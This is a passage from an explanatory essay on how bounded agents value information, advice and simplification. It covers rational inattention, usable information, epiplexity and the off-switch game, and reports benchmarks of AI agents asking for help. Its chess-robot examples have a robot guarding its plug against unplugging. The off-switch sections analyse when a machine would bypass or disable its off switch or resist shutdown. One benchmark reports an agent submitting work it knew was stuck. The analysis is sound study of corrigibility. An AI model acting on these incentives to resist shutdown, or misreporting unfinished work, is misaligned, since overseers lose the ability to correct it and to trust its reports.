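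If reading the schedule takes as long as playing one game, it is still worth reading when the chance of unplugging is 10 per cent. When the chance is 1 per cent, knowing who is coming would gain the robot only 0.98 of a game, so the robot should leave the schedule unread even if it is free.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had an earlier version of the theorem, explained it by saying that a person is "free to ignore the observation". The proof depends on this freedom. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a theorem about cautious agents that use a range of probabilities and judge each policy by its worst expected result in that range. Free information can be bad for such an agent if it must act on what it learns, but not if it may ignore it. A bounded agent may also ignore evidence, but this saves effort only if it does so before reading. It therefore has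 to make a rough estimate of a document's value without reading it.

A bounded agent may also be unable to work out what the evidence implies, which violates the assumption that it updates correctly. Ahmed and Salow cite work by Geanakoplos that traces failures of the theorem to habits such as taking signals at face value, forgetting, and failing to imagine possibilities. Evidence can lead an agent with these habits to make worse choices, even if the evidence takes no time or computation to read.

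Skyrms extends the theorem from observing to thinking. If an agent's present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to have after thinking, then thinking that uses no resources cannot lower its expected utility. When a computation has negative value in the metareasoning sense, the loss therefore comes entirely from the resources it uses. A bounded agent can treat reading as another computation, and read a document only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the resources needed to process it.

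### Rational inattention

Economists have a well-developed theory of agents in this position. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models people who observe the world through a channel of finite capacity, which limits how much their actions can depend on what they observe. Information is freely available to them, but they can take in only so much of it. Sims fixed the capacity, but many later models let the agent choose it and reduce the agent's utility in proportion to the amount chosen.

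The theory measures information by entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where *p_k* is the probability of possibility *k*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The cost of information is proportional to the amount by which the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty:

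$$\text{cost}=\lambda\big(H(\text{before})-\mathbb{E}[H(\text{after})]\big)$$

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, justify this by imagining someone who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which takes the same effort. The total effort is then proportional to the number of questions needed on average, if the person asks them as efficiently as possible.

They prove that the best strategy for such an agent leads it to choose option *i* with probability

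$$P(i\mid v)=\frac{p_i\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here *v_i* is the option's true value, and *p_i* is how often the agent chooses that option, averaged over everything that might be true. When information takes almost no effort to get (*λ* close to 0), the agent almost always picks the best option. As *λ* rises, the true values matter less and the agent's prior beliefs, which affect *p_i*, matter more. The agent makes mistakes, mostly by confusing options of similar value.

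Under this rule, the chess robot's attention can drop abruptly to zero. Suppose *λ* is 20 games, with entropy measured in natural logarithms, and the robot can learn as much or as little as it likes about whether someone is coming.

| Chance of unplugging | Value of free, complete information | What the inattentive robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 games | Never looks and never guards its plug |
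| 1% | 0.98 games | Looks a little, and guards its plug 94% of the time when someone is coming and 9% of the time when nobody is |
| 10% | 1.80 games | Always guards its plug, without looking |

At 1 per cent, the effort of becoming certain is equivalent to losing 1.12 games, which is more than certainty is worth. Forming a vague impression is equivalent to losing 0.40 games and raises expected wins from 99 to 99.74, so the robot does that instead. At 10 per cent it doesn't look, even though free information would be worth more to it there than in the other two cases. It guards its plug regardless, because with this *λ* the effort of even a rough check would outweigh the games saved by avoiding unnecessary guarding. So an agent that doesn't investigate a threat may still be protecting itself against it.

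Agents also leave facts unlearned for other reasons. Matějka and McKay prove that an optimal agent never gathers information to tell apart two situations in which it would do the same thing. A traveller who knows that the red bus and the blue bus are equally fast can ignore one of them, and a traveller who knows that the train is at least as good as the fastest bus need not learn anything about buses. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2019) shows that limited capacity also tends to make people choose among a few separate actions, and so repeat themselves. For example, a shop might alternate between a regular price and a sale price even though it could charge any price.

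Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, give a formula for the attention a manager should pay to changes in market conditions when setting a price:

$$\xi=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{2ra^2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here *σ*² is the variance of market conditions, *a* is how strongly the best price depends on them, and *r* is how much a pricing mistake matters. Attention, *ξ*, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If *ξ* is 0.75 and the typical change in conditions then halves, the variance falls to a quarter of its previous value and *ξ* drops to exactly zero.

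Maćkowiak and colleagues recommend the theory mainly for repeated decisions, in which people have had time to learn what is worth looking at. A driver about to hit another car will not quickly work out the ideal question to ask. The entropy measure also leaves out how hard it is to extract an answer. Telling 49 balls from 51 by counting is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but both count as the same one-bit question under this measure.

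### Usable information

This gap becomes much larger when the work is computation. Suppose the maintenance schedule is encrypted with a key too long for the robot to break. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text contains as much information about the unplugging as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on the reader. Let 𝓥 be the set of prediction methods the reader can use. Each method *f* takes some input *X* and assigns probabilities to the possible values of *Y*, the thing the reader wants to predict. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under its best available method, where the penalty is larger the less probability the method gave to what turned out to be true:

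$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The usable information in *X* about *Y* is how much *X* reduces the reader's uncertainty when predicting *Y*.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will unplug it tonight. Without the schedule, its uncertainty is 1 bit. The unencrypted schedule removes all of that uncertainty, so it contains 1 bit of usable information. The encrypted schedule contains almost none, because no method the robot can run predicts the outcome noticeably better with it than without it. Decrypting the schedule therefore creates nearly 1 bit of usable information.

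Shannon's theory rules this out because, by the data processing inequality, no computation on a message can increase what the message reveals about something else. Xu and colleagues show that their measure reduces to Shannon's when 𝓥 contains every possible method, so an ideal agent would have no use for the decrypted copy.

Like Good's theorem, the new measure depends on the reader being free to ignore information. Xu and colleagues require that the reader be able to make any of its possible predictions whatever input it receives. This ensures that usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can still be negative in a single case, meaning that the reader would have predicted better by ignoring its input.

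Usable information can also be asymmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from their product is hard, so the primes provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes. In Shannon's theory, two variables always carry the same amount of information about each other.

The measure takes the list of methods as given and scores predictions whether or not they matter to anyone, so it doesn't measure how much decryption is worth to an agent. To work that out, the agent needs the same comparison as before. With a 10 per cent chance of unplugging, a robot that had the key should decrypt the schedule if decrypting and reading it took less computing time than 1.8 games.

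### Epiplexity

An agent that learns can take something away from data besides the answer to today's question. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure how much reusable structure an observer with limited computing time could find in a set of data. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within *T* steps, and choose the one that minimises

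$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]$$

|*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once you have the program. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the winning program the epiplexity of the data, and the other term its time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity is the pattern that the observer can learn and time-bounded entropy is what still looks like noise.

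A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random, shows why the time limit matters. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, and an agent with unlimited computation could recover the seed from it. But if the generator is secure, the output looks like close to a million bits of noise to an agent with a realistic amount of time. That agent can learn almost nothing from the output and should discard it.

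In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells, each on or off. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so the difference lies in how much a limited observer can learn from their results.

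The order of the data matters too. In the same study, models were trained on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first is the harder order, because the models must infer the moves from the position instead of doing the routine work of following the moves to the position. With enough computation, the harder order had more apparent noise and more learnable structure, perhaps because it forced the models to represent the board better. With little computation, the two orders did not differ in this way.

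*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets. A bounded investor can learn more from central-bank statements and market reactions in their original order than from the same material shuffled. A risk model can learn about crises from simulated data, but it may have little structure left to learn if it already has the simulator's code.

Epiplexity does not measure what an agent should want to know. Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not depend on any particular task. The message "play the sacrifice" has almost no epiplexity, yet it might win the robot a game. An archive with high epiplexity might take longer to absorb than the tournament lasts.

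### What a cue is worth

The agent that must choose among 100 options already has all the facts, so nothing anyone tells it is news in Shannon's sense. Suppose that it can nevertheless get a list that marks each option as above or below 0.5. It will then evaluate only options marked above. If the best value so far is *m*, one more evaluation improves it on average by

$$\int_m^1 2(x-m)\,dx=(1-m)^2$$

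The expected gain from evaluating another option exceeds the 0.01 deducted for each evaluation until *m*, the value of the best option found so far, reaches 0.9. The agent therefore stops at the first option worth at least 0.9, which takes five evaluations on average instead of seven.

| Agent | Net result without marks | Net result with marks | Value of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the number of evaluations in advance | 0.810 | 0.869 | 0.059 |
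| Stops at the best threshold | 0.859 | 0.900 | 0.041 |
| Ideal agent | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |

The marks are worth most to the agent with the cruder search method. It would use them even if processing them lowered its payoff by as much as 0.059. They are worth nothing to the ideal agent, which already knows every value. Even a note naming the best option would be worth only 0.131 to the agent with the best threshold, because that is how far it falls short of the ideal agent.

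Whether the marks are worth reading also depends on how they are presented. If they come as a single document that takes 0.05 to process, the agent with the best threshold should refuse it. If the agent can instead read them one at a time at 0.0005 each, it will need only nine or ten and will have a net gain of 0.037, although reading all 100 would still take 0.05. Reading a mark is worthwhile if it takes no more than 0.005, half of what evaluating an option takes.

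A bounded agent therefore has reason to seek things that an ideal agent with the same evidence would not need, including cues about where to look, summaries, decrypted or reorganised copies of what it already has, and the saved results of earlier calculations. Answers from other agents can also help, but they raise questions of trust. A bounded agent also has reason to decline things an ideal agent would take, such as long documents that bear only slightly on its choice, patterns too deep for it to find, and facts that would not change what it does. Given a choice between an archive of its next opponent's games and a page about her weaknesses drawn from them, an ideal chess robot would take the archive, but one with only an hour to prepare may be better off with the page.

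### Does information remain a convergent goal?

The case for acquiring more information is unusually strong for ideal agents, because if Good's assumptions hold, no final goal gives them a reason to turn down free evidence. When evidence takes effort to use, an agent can have a reason to turn it down, depending on its final goal.

Tarsney's test, which asks whether an agent with random final goals would more likely than not pursue something, shows how much this matters. Imagine two equally likely states and two actions, and pick the utility of each action in each state at random between 0 and 1. Half of all such goals favour different actions in the two states, so half the agents would like to know the state, and the rest don't care. If finding out costs *c*, the share of goals that favour it is

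$$\tfrac12(1-2c)^4$$

This share is 46 per cent when *c* is 0.01, 20 per cent when it is 0.1, and 6 per cent when it is 0.2. The remaining agents are no longer indifferent and would rather not find out. So in this small example, most agents decline the information even when *c* is only 0.01.

An agent with more options has more use for information. With ten actions instead of two, the best action differs between the states for 90 per cent of goals, and most agents will still want to know the state if this takes little enough computation. Seeking information therefore remains a convergent goal only when the information is easy to use and bears on a choice among many actions.

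*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) takes a more optimistic view. It proposes agents that are rewarded for improving their own predictions and penalized for observation, action, computation and memory use. These agents would be curious by design, so their curiosity would not be evidence that information is a convergent instrumental goal. But Csaky also conjectures that the penalties would push agents towards better prediction even without that reward, because it would help them avoid wasted computation and constant relearning. Only bounded agents would have this convergent incentive. The conjecture is plausible for an agent that stays in one environment for a long time, but Csaky reports no experiments that test it.

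Bounded agents are also likely to differ more than ideal ones in what they learn. Ideal agents would all accept the same free evidence, whatever their goals. In the theory of rational inattention, what an agent learns depends on its preferences. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of someone who faces high overdraft fees and so reads a bank statement more carefully when the balance is negative. Similarly, an employer with one vacancy may need to know only whether an applicant is good enough, not how good.

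Collecting evidence can be worthwhile even when studying it is not. If storage takes almost no resources, an agent loses little by keeping a file it has no time to read, and it may later have a faster machine or face a decision to which the file is relevant. Since keeping the option to read the file later uses almost no resources, Good's argument applies to that option for nearly any goal. A bounded agent might therefore gather far more information than it ever uses.

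## When is advice worth asking for?

A weak chess player can learn a lot from a strong one, although both see the same board and know the same rules. An ideal agent could not learn this way from an adviser with the same evidence, because it would already have drawn every conclusion the adviser could offer. Advice can save a bounded agent computation, because someone else has already worked out the conclusion.

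Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, measures an agent's ability by how much work it needs to do a task, and a hint or an intermediate result reduces the work left to do. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. A paper posted the next day used a language model to inspect the computer-checkable version of the proof and built on it to prove a further result, without repeating the 88 hours of work. However, Sunehag notes that a proof found by extensive search may give mathematicians nothing they can reuse on related problems, in which case they will need to ask for advice again next time.

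### Finding an answer and checking it

An agent that can't do its adviser's computation may still be able to check the result. The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes takes 169 divisions, but checking the answer, 1,009 and 1,013, takes one multiplication. If the primes have ten digits each, the same search can take hundreds of millions of divisions, while the check still takes one multiplication. Better methods shorten the search, but it still takes more computation than the check. The adviser's honesty hardly matters here, because wrong factors give the wrong product.

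Many claims have no such short check. To confirm that a chess move is the best one, a player has to know that no other move is better. Sometimes an agent can check such a claim by questioning the adviser. Suppose a powerful adviser claims that two large networks have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The agent secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the adviser which network it started from. If the structures differ, the adviser can work out the answer every time, but if they are the same, the shuffled network contains no clue and the adviser has to guess. A lying adviser has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row.

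Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. Around 1990 they showed that a fast checker can use one to verify the answer to any problem that a machine could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the machine would take. But the adviser may need more computing power than any real adviser has.

### What an honest adviser is worth

The agent can partly check advice about the 100 options. It can evaluate the recommended option for 0.01 and learn its value, but it would have to evaluate the other 99 to be sure that none is better.

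If an honest adviser names the best option, the agent checks it once and ends up with 0.990 − 0.01 = 0.98. This is 0.17 more than it would get by evaluating nine options and taking the best, and 0.12 more than with the best stopping rule, but the same advice is worth nothing to an ideal agent.

Now suppose the agent isn't sure the adviser is honest, and puts the chance at *p*. If it has to follow the advice without checking it, and a dishonest adviser names an option at random, its expected value is 0.990*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). If a dishonest adviser names the worst option, the 0.5 drops to 0.01.

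| Comparison | Honesty needed if a bad adviser names a random option | Honesty needed if a bad adviser names the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| Following unchecked advice beats evaluating nine options | 63% | 82% |
| Following unchecked advice beats the best stopping rule | 73% | 87% |
| Checking the advice first beats the best stopping rule | any chance at all | 8% |
| Skipping the check beats checking | 97% | 99% |

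An agent that can check recommendations can benefit from an adviser it almost completely distrusts. If a recommendation is bad, the agent loses at most 0.01 by checking it and then searches as it would have done anyway. It should skip the check only when it is nearly certain the adviser is honest.

The check doesn't fully protect the agent. An adviser with its own interests could recommend an option worth 0.86 because it suits the adviser. The agent would evaluate that option, find it good enough, and never discover that another was worth 0.99. The adviser would then have made the choice, although the agent would be only slightly worse off than if it had searched alone.

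### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use much the same reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game*, a well-known argument that a machine could have a reason to let people switch it off. They imagine a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but which isn't sure what that is.

1. The robot has a plan that is worth *U* to the human. *U* may be negative. The human knows *U*, and the robot has only probabilities for it.
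2. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait.
3. If the robot waits, the human either lets it proceed, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human lets the robot proceed only if *U* is at least 0. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the benefit of a good plan and avoids the harm of a bad one. Its gain over the better of its other two choices is

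$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The value of letting the human decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether *U* is positive.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once therefore has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with a probability of 60 per cent, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90 per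 cent sure that she will like the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, with an expected utility of 40.5 compared with 40 for booking at once.

The robot in this game has a different goal from the chess robot. The chess robot is certain of its final goal, so a person reaching for its plug gives it no reason to think winning games is worth less than it supposed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot also has no incentive to wait if it treats the human as a random event, like a lightning strike. To have that incentive, it must think the human's choice depends on how good the plan is.

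### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about its task, and the toddler can't judge when to stop it.

In the hotel example, tolerance for mistakes shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, whatever is at stake. When Rob thinks the utility lies between −40 and 60, asking is better than booking as long as she is wrong less than 31 per cent of the time. When the range is −10 to 90, she must be wrong less than 1.2 per cent of the time. Mistakes by Rob have the same effect. Neth considers a noisy channel on which Rob may hear "yes" as "no", and even a small chance of this can make a confident Rob book without asking.

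People may be more careful when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that they are. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, and *π*′(*U*) is how quickly that probability rises as the plan gets better. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human responds strongly to how good the plan really is. The other term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve assumption, allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

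Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

Asking also takes up the human's time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that if asking reduces the human's utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the human is perfectly rational. The Rob who is 90 per cent sure would gain only 0.5 by asking, so it should book without asking if the interruption would reduce Alice's utility by more than that. When many agents share one human, they also have to queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets up an experiment in which agents choose suppliers without knowing the longest delivery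 time their client will accept. A rule decides when each agent searches the documents, does other work or asks, and which question the human answers.

### Does limited computation give a machine the same reason to defer?

Rob lacks a fact that Alice knows. Suppose instead that Rob has all her travel diaries, and that an ideal agent could work out from them exactly how much she would like the hotel. Rob has the evidence but hasn't done this reasoning, so its uncertainty is logical.

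The formula for Δ doesn't depend on where the robot's probabilities come from. If Rob's unfinished reasoning leaves it thinking that the utility is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, asking Alice is worth 8 more than booking, just as before. But Rob has to put sensible probabilities on conclusions it hasn't reached. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proposes a standard for the beliefs of reasoners with limited powers of deduction, including their beliefs about long computations, so the idea is at least coherent.

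But this reason to ask weakens as computation gets faster. Suppose Alice is wrong 5 per cent of the time and an interruption subtracts 1 from her utility, so that asking yields 15.7. If reading the diaries properly subtracts 6, Rob would get 12 by reading them, so it should ask. If a faster machine reduces the 6 to 2, Rob gets 16 by working out the answer itself, and it then learns nothing from Alice's approval. The value of advice about the 100 options falls in the same way. After one check, honest advice is worth 0.12 when each evaluation subtracts 0.01, 0.03 when it subtracts 0.001, and 0.006 when it subtracts 0.0001.

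*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes the end of this process. It proves that there is a best joint policy in which an AI system never waits for the human if it observes everything relevant that she does, and one in which it always waits if she observes everything relevant that it does. The players in this game draw all the right conclusions from what they observe, so an AI with the same evidence as the human doesn't need her opinion. A machine with limited computation could still need it, but only until it has reached the conclusions she has drawn from that evidence.

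Faster hardware doesn't remove uncertainty that comes from missing evidence, but an agent with this uncertainty won't always defer. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a human knows which version of an operating system she has, and her assistant knows which version some file-deleting code was written for. Old code on the new system does little harm, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. The pair's expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can lead the assistant to ask less often.

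A machine that lacks only computation has no special reason to consult a human. Another program that had read the diaries would do as well as Alice, or better if it made fewer mistakes. So the argument supports asking whichever source can answer most reliably and with the least computation, and that will often not be a person.

Limited computation also does not always produce uncertainty that the machine can act on. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's tastes from 30 error-prone choices, using four methods that needed different amounts of computation. The method that needed the least computation kept only a single best estimate, and the robot that used it never deferred. With the other three, which tracked how wrong the estimate might be, the robot sometimes deferred, and the choice among them made little difference. (By a related argument, *Why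 AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that a machine supervised by a fallible human will avoid supervision unless it is uncertain.) The method that saves the most computation can therefore be one that does not represent doubt, and a machine that uses it has no reason to ask for advice even when it is ignorant.

A different shortcut has the opposite effect. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer what a human wants from the human's orders. If such a robot picks the estimate that best explains the orders, without weighing it against prior beliefs, it follows the first order whenever any other robot of this kind would. The choice of shortcut can therefore matter as much as the amount of computation it saves.

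Neth argues that a machine that realises it may update its probabilities wrongly sometimes has a reason to refuse free information, including a human's verdict on its plan. Exact updating is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, and even approximate updating is hard in this sense.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys less as it learns what the human wants, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly. But a robot whose model omits something she cares about obeys less than it should, whereas one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. More computation would not add the missing feature, and the robot would become confident in its mistake sooner.

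A machine may also expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the human is not the only source of information, the robot may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. Further thinking is another such source, so a slow machine that expects to work out the answer tomorrow has some reason to prevent anyone from switching it off today.

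### How people decide when to get help

People face a similar choice whenever they write a list, use a calculator or ask a colleague instead of working something out in their heads. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. Sam Gilbert and colleagues have studied it with a memory game in which players earn full points for each item they remember unaided and fewer points per item if they set reminders. A player who remembers 60 per cent of the items unaided, at 10 points each, averages 6 points an item, so they should use a reliable reminder whenever it earns more than that. Players tend to set reminders even when they would score more without them, partly because they underestimate their memory.

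Confidence seems to affect how much advice an agent seeks, separately from ability. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which less confident people sought more information even when they were no less accurate. An agent that misjudges its own ability will ask for too much advice or too little, however well it understands what it loses by asking.

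### Do AI agents ask when they should?

Until recently, AI assistants rarely asked clarifying questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored assistants on whether they do, and the average was 24.2 per cent. Twelve of the older models scored below 10 per cent, but the newest at the time scored between 62 and 81 per cent.

Agents that carry out long tasks have to notice for themselves when information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or obscured. For instance, an agent might have to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without being told how short a stop must be to count as quick. The agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about a missing detail. The figures below are for four leading models of early 2026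 and count a task as passed if the model solved it in at least one of three attempts.

| Type of task | Passed with all details supplied | Passed when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 86–91% | 5–39% |
| Software engineering | 67–85% | 1–9% |

The scoring exaggerates the failure somewhat, because an agent passes only if it resolves every gap. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41 per cent of the time. But none of these agents came near 80 per cent. The best found 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks, and every agent found less than half of them in the software tasks.

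The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the problem more often, but in 45 per cent of one class of failures it acknowledged that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward for useful questions and a penalty for irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on either database or software tasks also helped it with the other.

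These agents needed facts that no amount of thinking would have supplied. The experiment by You and colleagues comes closer to advice as bought computation, because its multiple-choice questions were ones that a better reasoner could often answer unaided. Seven fairly small open models each faced 2,291 questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a model could either answer for itself or take the answer of an expert with a stated accuracy, minus a fee and a charge for waiting. A model that wants the highest expected score should ask only if

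$$\text{its chance of being right}<\text{the expert's accuracy}-\text{fee}-\text{waiting charge}$$

When the waiting charge was 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert could score at most −0.5, while a wrong answer of its own would have scored 0. The models still asked between 21 and 94 per cent of the time. A small charge made four of them ask more often than when waiting was free. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent, with no charges, should have increased asking by at least 42 percentage points in every model, but the largest increase was under 6. The models asked more when they were less confident, as people do, but they mostly ignored the charges and the expert's accuracy.

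You and colleagues had switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, which may explain part of this. Results varied widely in a broader test of 46 models, some of them much more capable. At the highest charge, 28 models clearly asked for advice on more than 5 per cent of questions, and 16 on more than half.

The models seem to have difficulty combining the numbers. All seven could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers, but they chose correctly only 59 to 69 per cent of the time when they had to work out from the accuracies and charges whether to ask. Training reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59 to 87 per cent in the three models that received it, but it also made them less consistent across situations in which asking was worth exactly the same. In a separate task with eight models, a simple rule outside the model compared the expected scores and chose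 whose answer to use. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. The rule worked about as well using only each model's average accuracy as it did using the model's confidence in each answer. A designer can therefore do in advance much of the reasoning about when to ask, instead of leaving it to the agent.

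## When does it pay to make the surroundings simpler?

A bounded agent can also make a decision easier by giving itself less to think about. Someone planning a route across a crowded living room can simplify their model of the room by ignoring the furniture that isn't in the way, or simplify the room itself by pushing that furniture against the wall. Moving the furniture changes the room for everyone who uses it, whereas a simplified model affects other people only through what the agent then does.

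### Leaving things out of the model

A chess player usually thinks about a few pieces that affect one another, and ignores the rest of the board. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, give a formula for how much to leave out. Let *c* be the set of details that the agent includes in its model, and *π_c* the best plan according to that model. The value of the model is

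$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-C(c)$$

where *C* is the cost of thinking about that many details and *U* is the utility of following the plan in the real world. *U* has to refer to the real world because a plan can look perfect in the model and still fail. If your model of the living room includes the coffee table but not the sofa, you may plan to drag the table across the room and then back into the sofa.

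Suppose the chess robot faces a 10 per cent chance of being unplugged. If its model leaves out the plug, it expects 100 wins but gets 90 on average, although guarding the plug would yield 98. The robot should therefore include the plug in its model if thinking about it takes less computing time than eight games. When the chance is 1 per cent, the best plan is to ignore the plug anyway, so a model without it leads to the same action with less computation. The danger is that the robot cannot tell from the smaller model that the chance has risen.

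To test whether people build models like this, Ho and colleagues had 161 participants steer a dot to a goal through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles on an 11-by-11 grid. In the formula, each step and each included obstacle reduced utility by 1, so an obstacle was worth including only if ignoring it would waste more than one step. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that were worth including under the formula, and the effect was large by the usual conventions.

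Because people might simply remember the obstacles they passed, another experiment used mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still affected which route was best. The obstacles disappeared from the screen as soon as the participant moved, and 78 participants later had to say which of two places had contained one. The formula predicted both how accurately they remembered and how confident they were. In two comparison groups that did no planning, 88 people looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and 80 followed a trail along earlier participants' routes. What these groups remembered did not fully account for what the planners remembered.

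Ho and colleagues also considered ten rival explanations, including the idea that people search promising routes and notice obstacles only as a side effect. They combined these with a version of their own model in which people can change what they include as they go. On each of the nine measures, removing their model's predictions worsened the fit either the most or the second most.

This is good evidence that people leave out much of what doesn't matter to their plans. Ho and colleagues also conclude that people balance simplicity and usefulness optimally, but that is harder to establish. Their predictions matched people's responses better once they allowed for biases such as a tendency to keep to the edge of the maze. The study also leaves open how anyone finds a good model. To find the best ones, the researchers tried all 128 combinations of seven obstacles and computed a plan for each,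 which is far more work than planning once with every obstacle included. A bounded agent needs a quicker way to guess what it can ignore, and the guess may be wrong.

### Moving things to save thought

An agent can sometimes act on the world just to make its next thought easier. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) define an epistemic action as a physical action whose main function is to reduce the memory, steps or risk of error involved in the agent's thinking. A pragmatic action brings the agent physically closer to its goal. Kirsh and Maglio found both kinds in the video game Tetris, where players turn and shift falling shapes to form complete rows.

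If players decided where a shape should go before turning it, a shape with four distinct orientations would need between zero and three quarter turns, or 1.5 on average. Players turned shapes of every type more than this calculation predicts. A player who turns a shape too far may need three more turns to bring it back, which counts against the explanation that players were starting early on a first guess and then correcting it. Players sometimes started turning a shape within a tenth of a second, before they could see all of it.

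Kirsh and Maglio suggest that players turn shapes on the screen partly to avoid turning them in their heads. A turn on the screen can take as little as 0.1 seconds, plus perhaps 0.2 to select the key, whereas they estimate that a mental turn takes 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. The estimate comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes matched, so it probably includes time spent recognising the shapes and pressing a button. But turning the shape on the screen would still be quicker if a mental turn took only half as long as estimated.

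The clearest epistemic action was moving the shape to the wall and back before dropping it, which achieved nothing physically. Players did this in about 1 per cent of drops. When experts did it, the shape then fell 20 squares on average, compared with about 16 in ordinary drops. The further a shape has to fall, the harder it is to judge by eye which column it will land in, and counting squares from the wall reduces the risk of a mistake. Maglio and Kirsh's *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* found that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve, which would be surprising if those moves were mostly errors.

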